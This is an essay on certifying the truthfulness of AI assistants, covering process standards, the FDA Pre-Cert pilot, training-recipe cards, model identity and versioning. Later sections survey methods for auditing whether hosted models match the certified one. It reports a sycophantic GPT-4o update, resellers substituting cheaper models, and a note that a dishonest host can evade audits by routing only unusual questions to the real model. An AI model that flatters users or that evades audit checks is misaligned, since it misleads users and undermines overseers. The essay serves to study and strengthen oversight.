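The pace of change is hard to dispute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a correct audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors also have decades of practice checking procedures, in fields from quality management to information security. The last premise is much weaker, because a firm can follow an orderly procedure and still check for the wrong thing.

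Suppose the tenants' firm runs a broad knowledge test before every release, files the results and has a manager sign them. An auditor would find a rule, evidence that staff follow it and a named person in charge. But four of the five warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained would have passed the knowledge test while making many more mistakes.

A procedure can also test for the right thing with too few questions to catch bad versions reliably. Suppose the firm asks each new version 50 housing questions and releases it if at most one answer is false. A version with a true falsehood rate of 1% passes 91% of the time, but a version with a rate of 4%, twice the certified limit, still passes 40% of the time. If the firm tests 26 versions a year and one in ten has a 4% rate, about one bad version a year reaches tenants. An auditor who checked only whether the firm tests every version would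 approve this procedure.

If the firm used 500 questions and allowed five false answers, a version that answers falsely 4% of the time would almost never pass. But that would take the same 125 hours of reading that certifying the process was meant to avoid. The time has to be saved some other way, probably with an automated judge that the certifier checks for accuracy once and the firm then uses on every release. So an auditor who wants to say anything about truthfulness has to examine the questions, the pass mark and the judge, which is a large part of the work of testing a product.

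### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

The main process certificate for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't require that examination. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. A company assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match, and a document called the statement of applicability defines what the certificate covers. Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, the auditor's job includes making sure that the company has identified the controls its own risk assessment calls for. A company that judged a 5% falsehood rate acceptable could pass if it managed that risk in an orderly way.

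The certificate can also cover very little. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that the certified "organisation" may be a single department. It adds that a newly formed company may be able to earn the certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that its procedures and governance are in place. The tenants' firm could therefore, in principle, be certified before its assistant had answered any questions. The consortium also knows of no widely adopted standard that fully deals with how a model's performance drifts when a company retrains it, the problem that made process certification attractive.

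An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally runs for three years. The auditor does a two-stage audit at the start, a lighter one in each of the next two years and a full one before expiry. The company must also tell its certifier without delay about matters that could affect the management system. NABCB's examples include new owners, the departure of key staff, a new address and major changes to processes. A new language model isn't among them, so a company that replaced its model the week after an audit would probably not have to notify the certifier, provided its processes stayed the same.

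Most of the best-known AI developers now have this certificate. CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, and adds that the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs to Achieve ISO* also reports Anthropic's certification. The certificates differ in scope. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes a management system that covers its consumer and business products and its models. Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its office software and the Gemini app, while IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models.

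These companies' models differ widely in accuracy. In the closed-book FACTS test, Claude 4.5 Opus gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro. Both developers hold the certificate, so a buyer can't use it to choose between them on truthfulness. The certificate is better evidence that someone at the company will deal with a mistake once it is found.

The first standard written to help companies comply with the AI Act is also about process. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and CEPA says it covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls.

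### The FDA's attempt to assess developers

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, to find out whether it could assess a developer thoroughly and then review each of its products more lightly. Software that diagnoses or treats patients counts as a medical device, and its makers often update it many times a year. But the FDA reviews devices one at a time, under a legal framework from 1976.

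FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* summarises the plan's four components. The FDA would appraise the company's "organizational excellence", decide whether a product needed review before sale, shorten that review if it did, and monitor how the product performed in use. The appraisal covered patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and what the agency called a proactive culture.

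The FDA included only nine companies because US law requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more people or firms identical questions. Its staff visited the companies or interviewed them remotely, and collected about 250 measures that software makers use to track their own work, such as complaints, defects and how often they withdraw a release.

The agency then tested the appraisals on applications it had already reviewed, checking whether a summary of the company's appraisal could replace some of the usual software paperwork. In July 2019, the FDA announced that these tests supported the shorter review (Mulero, 2019, *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot*). It also planned to run mock reviews alongside real ones for new devices, without letting the mock results affect its decisions.

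FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why the mock reviews went badly. The agency could formally use its new approach only for devices on the De Novo route, a legal route for new types of device with no equivalent on the market. With nine companies in the pilot, that left few devices to try it on. Any special rules the agency set for a participant's device would also have applied to later equivalents from companies it had never appraised. It also could not require participants to provide extra information. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.

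The FDA closed the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that its plan wasn't practical without new legislation. McCarty (2022), in *FDA’s pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority*, noted that the missing legal powers had compromised both the pilot and the programme meant to follow it. Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the agency, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves a second look and more support from Congress.

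The legal explanation is fair but incomplete, because the FDA also reported a finding that new powers wouldn't change. Appraising the organisation could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, the FDA needed further work before it could identify any for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The FDA would have kept testing clinical performance product by product, and the closest equivalent for the tenants' assistant is whether its answers are true.

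The pilot also didn't test the weakest premise, that rigorous processes result in safe and effective software, which the FDA listed among its three "fundamental premises". To test it, the agency would have needed many companies with good and bad appraisals and a record of how their products later performed. The pilot had only nine volunteers with few devices between them, and the first appraisals had no criteria fixed in advance.

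The most useful lesson for a truthfulness certifier is about what to inspect. The FDA learned more from a company's running measurements than from its written procedures alone. It also saw companies at different levels of maturity. Some could show that staff followed the documented process, some that they collected measurements, and the best could point to a particular occasion when a measurement had led them to change a product. A certifier visiting the tenants' firm could likewise ask for the last release that the firm held back, and for the figures that made it do so. (The FDA now approves some planned changes in advance, device by device, which a later section covers.)

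### Overseeing AI companies as a whole

The case for company-level AI oversight comes mostly from people worried about catastrophes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that US rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the few companies that build it, with less weight on particular models or uses. A company might be covered if, for example, it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

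They compare drugs with banking. Once a pill has shipped, little the manufacturer does can make it more dangerous, so regulators approve drugs one by one. A failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators supervise the bank. A chatbot is more like the bank's product than the pill, because its developer can change it at any time.

Their other argument applies to any certificate for a model or an application, because somebody has to define when a changed product counts as a new one. Developers make new models by fine-tuning, combining and adding software to old ones. A rule that treats every small tweak as a new model is unworkable, and a list of the changes that matter could easily miss important ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report regularly on everything they are training or running, and whenever they make a major decision that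 could bring substantial capability gains or risks. This removes the need to define when a model counts as new, but someone still has to judge which decisions are major.

Much of the rest of their case doesn't carry over to truthfulness. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about a thief stealing an algorithm, an insider sabotaging safety systems, or a model learning to deceive its developers during training. A test of the finished product could miss all of these. But a falsehood reaches the user in an answer, and a certifier can find it by asking questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also leaves out the tenants' firm, since they expect five to ten American companies to be at the frontier. They concede that they have no very good answer for serious risks from systems behind the frontier.

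The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has worked out in more detail how outsiders could examine a whole company. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, announced the nonprofit in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In an interview on the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for moving the unit of analysis from models to the organisations that build them.

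Brundage and colleagues warn against abstraction errors, which are conclusions about the whole drawn from a part that happened to be easy to examine. An auditor might test a developer's flagship model and miss a riskier variant made for one customer, or test the right model with one set of filters and search sources that the developer later changes. Both could happen in a truthfulness audit. The large developer might have an excellent newest model and an older, cheaper one that invents statutes, and the tenants' firm might be renting the cheaper one.

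The proposal keeps product testing and sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, with access to several versions and settings and some internal information. The next level takes months and covers company practices more broadly. The top two, which would address deliberate deception by the company, aren't feasible yet. Auditors would occasionally do deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and use automated checks for things that change quickly, such as settings. Each finding would include a list of its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true.

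That last rule is worth copying in a truthfulness certificate, whatever unit it covers. The proposal as a whole is a poorer fit because it was designed for large harms. It does include false medical information among the failures that developers need to prevent. But its comparison of risk categories with 300 recorded AI incidents excluded those without very significant harm, such as a machine-learning book with invented citations. Many of the errors that a truthfulness certificate should count are about as serious as that one.

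Readers can also make the opposite abstraction error. Someone who learns that a developer passed a company-wide audit may infer that its chatbot's answer about eviction is correct, although the auditors may never have asked the chatbot about housing.

Opponents of this approach doubt that companies will follow good procedures when these become expensive. ARI, an American advocacy group, notes that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years. A company that writes the procedure its auditor checks can also rewrite it. An outside rule-maker would help, and Lawfare has published a proposal for an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Critics of such bodies expect the industry to capture them. The proposal relies on careful design of the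 body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency to prevent this.

### The training recipe as a smaller unit

A process can be much smaller than a company. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) propose documenting a "model recipe", which is everything except chance that determines the result of fine-tuning: the base model, the training data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and the rules for what varies at random. Each execution of the recipe, called a run, produces a slightly different model because the computer draws the examples, their order and some starting values at random.

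This matters because people often don't use the model that the publisher tested. A fine-tuning service applies the same procedure to each customer's data, and a firm retrains its model when its data change. Developers usually describe a fine-tuned model in a model card, a short public document about its training and test scores. Choi and colleagues examined the cards of 300 fine-tuned language models on the hub Hugging Face, the 100 most downloaded and 200 drawn at random from the next 4,900. None of the cards reported how often training fails, and only three gave results from more than one run. More than half of the cards in the random group listed the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. In 84% of those, the seed was 42, the software's default.

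To see what the missing figure might be, Choi and colleagues trained detectors that decide whether an answer is a hallucination. They combined nine base models with four amounts of training data, which gave 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. They scored each detector by averaging the share of hallucinated answers it caught and the share of correct answers it let through, so guessing scores about 0.5. A run failed if its detector scored below 0.70.

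One recipe, built on the RoBERTa-large model, had an average score of 0.884. Most of its runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 fell below 0.70, several of them near the level of guessing. A buyer who saw only the average would expect a fairly good detector, but the recipe almost always produced either an excellent one or a bad one. Of the 27 recipes whose average met the threshold, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

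Publishers can unintentionally hide how often a recipe fails by releasing the best of several runs. Two of the surveyed cards stated that the released model was the best of three. If a recipe fails one time in five, all three runs fail only 0.8% of the time, so the publisher will nearly always have a good model to release. A customer who runs the recipe once has a 20% chance of getting a bad one.

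### Why 59 clean runs are enough

Choi and colleagues would add a "recipe card" to the model card. The recipe card would give the pass mark, the number of runs, the number that failed and an upper limit on the true failure rate. Whoever trains the model must set the pass mark and the number of runs before starting, and must count every run, including any they would rather discard.

If a recipe's true failure rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance that 59 in a row succeed is (1 − p)^59. That is about 0.049 when p is 5%, and lower when p is higher. So if a certifier accepts only recipes with 59 clean runs, a recipe that fails at least 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of being accepted. This is what it means to bound the failure rate at 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 runs the chance is 0.051, slightly above the 5% limit.

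In general, the certifier needs the smallest number n for which (1 − tolerated failure rate) to the power n is at most the accepted chance of error. The figure of 149 clean answers needed to support a 2% limit comes from the same formula.

| Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Clean results needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |

Requiring a clean record is harsh, because a recipe that fails just 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. Choi and colleagues therefore also allow some failures. With 59 runs, a 10% limit on the failure rate and 90% confidence, a recipe can fail twice and still pass. With three failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 11%, so the recipe card reads "not established". This means that the evidence is too thin, not that the recipe is bad.

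### From detectors to chat models

The tenants' firm would like to certify its recipe once and then retrain every month, but Choi and colleagues' definition rules this out because a recipe with new data counts as a new recipe. Their reason for this definition was practical. They took four procedures they had used on a question-answering task and used them to retrain on dialogue and summaries.

| Base model | Failed runs, question answering | Failed runs, dialogue | Failed runs, summaries |
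|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 of 59 | 20 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| BERT-large | 11 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-base | 46 of 59 | 21 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 26 of 29 |

BERT-base had a perfect record on the original task and failed in most runs on dialogue. A month's worth of new housing questions is a much smaller change than a new task, so the firm's failure rate would probably change less, but nobody has measured by how much. The firm could count each monthly retraining as one trial of its whole procedure, including the changing data, but collecting 59 trials would take almost five years.

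Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which choose between two labels, while a chat model writes sentences. The experiments show that one recipe can produce very different models, that an average can hide this, and that the settings matter. Of the training runs of Mistral-7B, a general language model, 21% failed with one set of training settings and 2% with another. The arithmetic also holds for any product that a tester can pass or fail. The failure rates don't carry over to chat models, because some of the detectors collapsed to guessing, which is a much larger change than a chat model going from 1% to 3% false answers.

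Choi and colleagues ran two recipes for models that write short answers from a supplied passage. The recipe using the larger model, Qwen3-14B, matched the reference answer 75% of the time on average. Seven of its 59 runs fell below 70%, but only one fell below 50%. This looks more like ordinary variation with one collapse than like RoBERTa-large's split between excellent and useless runs, though two recipes are too few to generalise from.

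Grading time is the larger obstacle. A computer can grade a detector immediately because the correct labels are already known, and all 59 runs took under seven minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B. For the tenants' assistant, at 500 answers a run, lawyers would have to read 29,500 answers, which would take 7,375 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. The firm would need an automated judge, or would have to settle for testing only the model it plans to release. Choi and colleagues agree that a recipe card doesn't replace that test. They also warn against treating an established verdict as a safety certificate, since it covers one pass mark on one set of test data.

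The recipe card does fit a smaller part of the assistant, such as a detector that the firm trains to stop unsupported answers before the tenant sees them. If the training run collapses, the detector may flag nothing, which looks to the firm the same as an assistant that never makes things up. The evidence applies almost directly to this detector and each run costs little, so the certifier could reasonably ask for all 59 runs.

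## Whether the system in use is still the one that was certified

Certifying a recipe or a firm's way of working shows what sort of assistant the firm tends to produce, but a tenant with an eviction notice uses one particular assistant on one particular day. Whether the certificate applies to that assistant depends on whether it is the same as the one the certifier tested last month, and on whether copies running at the same time, such as the one on the firm's website and the one it supplies to a charity, are the same as each other. Philosophers call the first diachronic identity (sameness over time) and the second synchronic identity (sameness between two things at one time). The two are separate, because a firm could keep its website assistant unchanged for a year while the charity's copy runs on a cheaper host that has compressed the model.

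### When a changed system counts as the same one

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) offers one test for both questions. It borrows from philosophers of technology the idea that an artefact's identity depends on what it is for and what counts as working properly in its setting. For an AI system, that gives three things to compare. The function is the job its designers built it to do. The trustworthiness profile is the list of qualities it must have, with a way of measuring each. The trustworthiness level is a single score for how well it meets the list on a given date. A system remains the same from one date to another if all three stay the same, and two copies are the same system on a given date if they match on all three.

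Ferrario's earlier *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives a toy example in which the score depends only on accuracy. The score is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. In this example, a system remains the same system if its accuracy falls from 95% to 91%, but not if it falls from 91% to 89%.

The bands keep small changes from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a certifier instead counted two versions as the same whenever their accuracy was within two points. A version at 95% would match one at 93%, which would match one at 91%, and after ten updates the assistant could be at 75% without ever having failed a comparison. Systems in the same band can't drift apart like this. The drawback is that a test can put a system near the edge of a band in the wrong one. If the tenants' assistant has a true falsehood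 rate of 1.9%, a 500-question test will put it above 2% about one time in three, and a certifier who applied the criteria literally would then announce a new system although nothing had changed.

Ferrario's main example of a system changing over time is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory outbreak hits older people hardest, so the patients no longer resemble those in the developer's data. The developer retrains the model every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness by age, and extends the explanations that clinicians see. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the developer doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the developer insists that the system is still the same. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations have become tautologies that don't help them talk with patients' families.

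By Ferrario's criteria, the clinicians are right unless the original assessment allowed for these changes, because the fairness constraints and new explanations altered the list of required qualities. That makes sense for a hospital deciding whether to reassess the whole product. But if the software had been certified for accuracy alone, nothing in this case would have made that certificate false. A certifier of truthfulness should therefore keep the profile short, limited mostly to falsehoods and refusals, so that a version with faster replies or a new layout doesn't count as a new system.

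A stricter rule would call a system new whenever any weight changed, so the hospital would have a new system after every night's retraining. This rule resembles mereological essentialism, the philosophical view that two objects are the same only if they consist of the same parts. The strict rule is easy to check, since a program can compare two files of weights in minutes. Ferrario's level takes more work to check, because someone has to put several hundred questions to the assistant again to find out whether it is still in its band. The certifier hoped to avoid that work.

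The strict rule also misses failures that occur without any change to the files. When the outbreak began, the software faced a new mix of patients before anyone had changed its weights, and its accuracy could have fallen that week. A reform of tenancy law can make the tenants' assistant less accurate overnight in the same way. Changed files are therefore a useful warning, but the certifier needs a measured falsehood rate to decide whether the change is serious. The certificate also needs an expiry date, because conditions can change while the files stay the same.

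In another of Ferrario's examples, a bug drops a fitness app below its level, engineers replace the model, and the app returns to its old score. His criteria oddly make the restored app a new one, just as he thinks a watch taken apart and reassembled is a different watch. A certifier needn't accept this, and can suspend the certificate for a day if a broken search tool pushes the assistant's falsehood rate to 6% on Monday and an engineer repairs it on Tuesday. *Operational Identity* (2026) describes a later version of his theory that distinguishes weaker and stronger kinds of sameness, but engineers still lack a method for recognising them in a running product.

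The EU's AI Act has a rule for when a changed high-risk system needs a new assessment, but Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for deciding whether two stand-alone systems on the market are the same. If a reseller gives a system a new name and interface and the original then turns out to be faulty, the authorities have no agreed way to decide whether the correction also applies to the reseller's version.

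### What a version name fixes

In practice, people identify a model by its name. Some names refer to a frozen snapshot, while others are aliases that the developer can point at a newer version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* shows that the two can look alike. Before its 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a date in each snapshot's name and offered shorter names that pointed to the newest snapshot. Since then, the short name has referred to a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's chat-latest name follows whichever model ChatGPT is using, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page lists no dated version of it. Google's *model versions* guide describes Gemini aliases that switch to newer versions automatically.

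| Name | What a customer gets | Can the model under it change? |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | A frozen snapshot | No |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The newest snapshot of that version | Yes |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | A frozen snapshot | No |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | A frozen snapshot | No, but OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026 |
| chat-latest | The model currently in ChatGPT | Yes |
| Google's auto-updated Gemini aliases | The newest stable model | Yes |

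Of the names claude-sonnet-4-5 and claude-sonnet-4-6, the developer can switch only the first to a different version of the model, and the names don't show this difference. A certificate should therefore give the model's name and state whether the developer has promised to keep the model fixed.

Part of an AI service can change even when the model snapshot is frozen. Anthropic doesn't alter the weights or configuration behind a model's name, but it may update the software around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling code. It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

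Automatic routing can also change the model in the middle of a user's day. GPT-5's router chose between a fast and a slow model for each question. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A certificate for GPT-5.4 Thinking might not have covered the answers those users got after reaching the limit.

Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, but it can give less notice for safety or legal reasons. Its schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from October 2026 to January 2027. A certificate for a product that runs on another company's model should expire no later than the model's retirement date.

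If the tenants' firm fine-tuned its model through OpenAI, it can use that model only until the base model shuts down. It would then need another supplier or a product without fine-tuning, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs.

Certifiers can lose access to a model before it is retired. Since 18 September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who were already using them. A product built on one can keep running, but a certifier who opens a new account to check the model will probably be denied access.

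### Changes under an unchanged name

The best-known early evidence of drift comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, but it improved on questions that require several steps. GPT-3.5 got much better at the prime number task over the same period. A certifier therefore can't assume that a newer version under the same product name is better at everything. Both GPT-4 versions were dated releases, so developers who had requested the March version by its full name kept it until it was retired. People who requested "GPT-4" moved to the June version automatically.

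OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clearer case of harm. By its own account, the company released the update in ChatGPT on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it released the update anyway. The product was still called GPT-4o throughout. A certifier repeating a test of neutral factual questions could easily have missed the change, just as standard benchmarks failed to detect the change in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models.

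Developers now announce more of their changes, but they don't always say what changed. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and pointed it at a new model on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. The entries give the date and a link but don't list the changes. OpenAI recommends other models for products and offers chat-latest for trying out improvements, so these updates are expected. But the versions were only about four, six and nine weeks apart, and AIUC-1 certification takes most companies four to eight weeks, so a product built on chat-latest could have changed models before its auditors finished.

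In a second case from the same log, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had made them worse at understanding pictures. It kept the names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the tenants' assistant let people photograph a letter from their landlord, a test on 23 September would have described a version that was replaced on the 25th. The change was an improvement and OpenAI announced it, but a certifier who only compared the model's name with the certificate would have missed it.

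### Copies that differ under one name

Two copies of a system can also become different without a central update. In Ferrario's example, a company sells the same tool for spotting small bone fractures to two hospitals on the same day. One hospital retrains its copy often, on varied and carefully checked data, while the other retrains rarely and without proper tests. After some time, a patient may get different results at each hospital, and by Ferrario's criteria the two copies are no longer the same system, even if they share a name.

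An open-weights model can also differ between the companies that host it. Hosts commonly save money on running a large model by quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit copy, but it rounds every weight heavily, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 16-bit number can take 65,536. Hosts also choose their own sampling settings and sometimes add a system prompt, often without telling customers.

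Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 hosted services from nine companies offering four of Meta's Llama models. For their main test, they sent each host 25 prompts asking it to continue passages from Wikipedia and collected ten answers to each prompt. They then did the same with the weights that Meta had published. Their program counted the positions where the characters in each pair of answers matched. If answers from the same source matched each other clearly more often than they matched answers from the other source, the host was probably serving something different from the published model.

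In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services failed. Perplexity's services failed every test, and those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed all of theirs. (Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together, and say that no host learned of the results before publication.) Some differences were large, with Perplexity's version of one small Llama model about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two companies had disclosed any optimisation that could change the answers.

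However, the test measures how much answers differ, and a different answer may be just as true. Gao and colleagues could check accuracy on just one set of prompts, coding problems, where the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracy was. Compression can make answers worse. For example, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B answered some problems with strings of nonsense. But accuracy on coding is a poor guide to accuracy on housing law, so a certifier who finds that the charity's host uses a 4-bit copy should test that copy on the housing questions.

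Resellers are a worse problem. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and examined eight models on each of three. Using a program that recognises models by their answers to chosen questions, they found that 11 of the 24 offerings looked like a different model from the one advertised. GPT-5 from two of the sellers most resembled a small open model called GLM-4.

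The accuracy results are more alarming, and they don't always match the identification results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a legal reasoning test, the resellers' versions scored 40 to 43 points lower than Google's. Yet the recognition program identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Either the program was wrong three times, or the resellers used the right model and something else, perhaps a setting or a faulty connection, ruined its answers. In another case, a reseller's GPT-4o mini behaved like a different model, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 1.7 points below the real GPT-4o mini on a science test, so a buyer who tested the substitute only on science questions would have been satisfied with it. On competition mathematics, however, it scored 3%, against 14% for the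 real GPT-4o mini.

### Checking a match from the outside

Evans and colleagues made certification depend on a guarantee that the deployed system is the certified one. Certifiers can provide this guarantee in several ways. The easiest is to fingerprint the weights, as they can also do with the system prompt and the library. The certifier prints the fingerprint on the certificate, returns unannounced, and checks that the files in use still produce the same one. This only works if the certifier can get to the files, which the owner of a closed model is unlikely to allow, and if the computer that answers tenants really loads the files the certifier checked. Even a harmless change of file format changes the fingerprint.

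For an outsider with no access to files, the alternative is statistical comparison through the public interface. Gao and colleagues' test does this for less than a dollar per service, but it has a weakness as an audit. Honest hosts differ too, because they use different temperatures, penalties for repetition and default prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for this. Their auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and sends the host 200 ordinary questions. For each answer, a program works out how improbable the text is according to the auditor's copy, compared with text that the copy would normally write:

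z = (improbability of the answer − expected improbability) / standard deviation

If a host uses an unusual temperature setting, all the scores shift together, so the program searches for the temperature at which they center on zero. An answer from another model tends to stay improbable at any temperature. The program counts the answers with z-scores above 3 and flags the host if there are more than honest settings usually produce.

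On 26 honest hosts, the method gave a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. Mei and colleagues then simulated hosts that sent one request in ten to a cheaper model. If the certified model has a falsehood rate of 1% and the substitute 11%, this raises the customer's rate to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%, which reaches the limit. With 200 questions, the method caught the cheating host at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Gao and colleagues' test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, never caught it.

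The three weak results all came from swapping in the previous release of the same model. In one of them, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 questions. So a host that stays on the previous release without saying so is the hardest kind to catch, and an ordinary update also swaps closely related versions.

The method also flags changes other than a swap. When a host added its own system prompt, the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. Hosts that had compressed the model to 4 bits passed audits with short answers, partly because Mei and colleagues include compressed copies among the honest settings. A truthfulness certifier might well do the opposite, accepting a declared system prompt and rejecting an undeclared 4-bit copy.

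Closed models need another approach, since outsiders can't run a copy. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the developer's official service and identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls, although 16 controls are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest host can evade such tests by recognising unusual questions and sending only those to the real model. An auditor of the tenants' assistant should therefore ask questions that look like tenants' questions. Developers are also removing some of the access that outsiders could use for testing. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra customers can no longer set the temperature or see the probabilities of individual words.

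Hardware attestation gives a firmer answer but requires the host's cooperation. It uses processors that have a secret key built in by the chipmaker and can run a program in a sealed area. When the host loads a model there, the processor computes fingerprints of the software and the weights and signs them with the key. The certifier's program checks the signature against the chipmaker's public records, then compares the fingerprints with those on the certificate. If they match, that machine is running the certified weights. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers have evaluated this method for hosted open models. Mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust the chipmaker, but they were far too slow when Gao and colleagues reviewed them. One proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model.

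Attestation covers only what the host loads into the sealed area. If the firm keeps its system prompt on another server, someone can later add "be brief and sound confident" and the signature will still match.

| Change since the test | File fingerprints | Comparison through the interface | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Detects it if the certifier can reach the files in use | Usually detects it, but often misses the previous release | Detects it |
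| 4-bit copy | Detects it | Depends on whether the test treats compression as honest | Detects it |
| Edited system prompt | Detects it if the prompt has its own fingerprint | Often detects a change but can't tell it from a swapped model | Detects it only if the sealed area holds the prompt |
| Outdated library after a reform | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row covers changes in the world, which only a fresh set of questions with up-to-date answers will catch. Surprise audits are therefore the most complete remedy. The certifier opens an ordinary account, asks the kind of question the certificate covers, and has the answers judged. Audits are too expensive to run every week, so penalties matter. Suppose a host saves £20,000 a year by using a cheaper model, and an audit catches it 33% of the time, as API-TAIL did with short answers from one of the previous releases. With one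 audit a year, the fine has to exceed about £60,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Four audits raise the chance of catching the host at least once to 80%, which lowers the necessary fine to about £25,000.

Frequent audits also flag honest hosts. At the highest false-alarm rate Mei and colleagues measured, an honest host with four audits a year has a 25% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. A flag should therefore lead to an inspection of the configuration before any fine. Fines can't deter a change that the firm doesn't know about, such as an update to the developer's safety filters. To catch such changes, the firm should be required to run its own checks and the certifier to ask for the results.

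### When users' experience goes out of date

A change that a certifier would allow can still mislead the people who use the product. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines what happens when an expert user gets a different answer to the same input after an update and can't tell why. Users learn over months which outputs to trust, which to check and how to read the system's warnings, and an update can make what they learned wrong without anyone noticing.

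Suppose advisers at a housing charity use the assistant to handle 1,000 questions a month, half about deposits and half about evictions. It gives one wrong answer on deposits and nine on evictions. The advisers have learned that its eviction answers are less reliable, so they check all of those and pass on the deposit answers unchecked. One false answer reaches a tenant. Then an update reverses the pattern, with nine wrong answers on deposits and one on evictions. The falsehood rate is still 1%, well within the certificate's limit, so a test of the total rate would not detect the change. But the advisers still check only the eviction answers, so nine false answers now reach tenants.

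Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways users can fail to learn about such a change. It may never have been recorded. The record may be in technical documents that users never see, or it may reach them in a form they can't use. A doctor in an emergency department may be allowed to read the update notes but have no time to do so. Announcing every change doesn't solve this, because users soon stop reading the announcements, and stopping updates would let the system become outdated.

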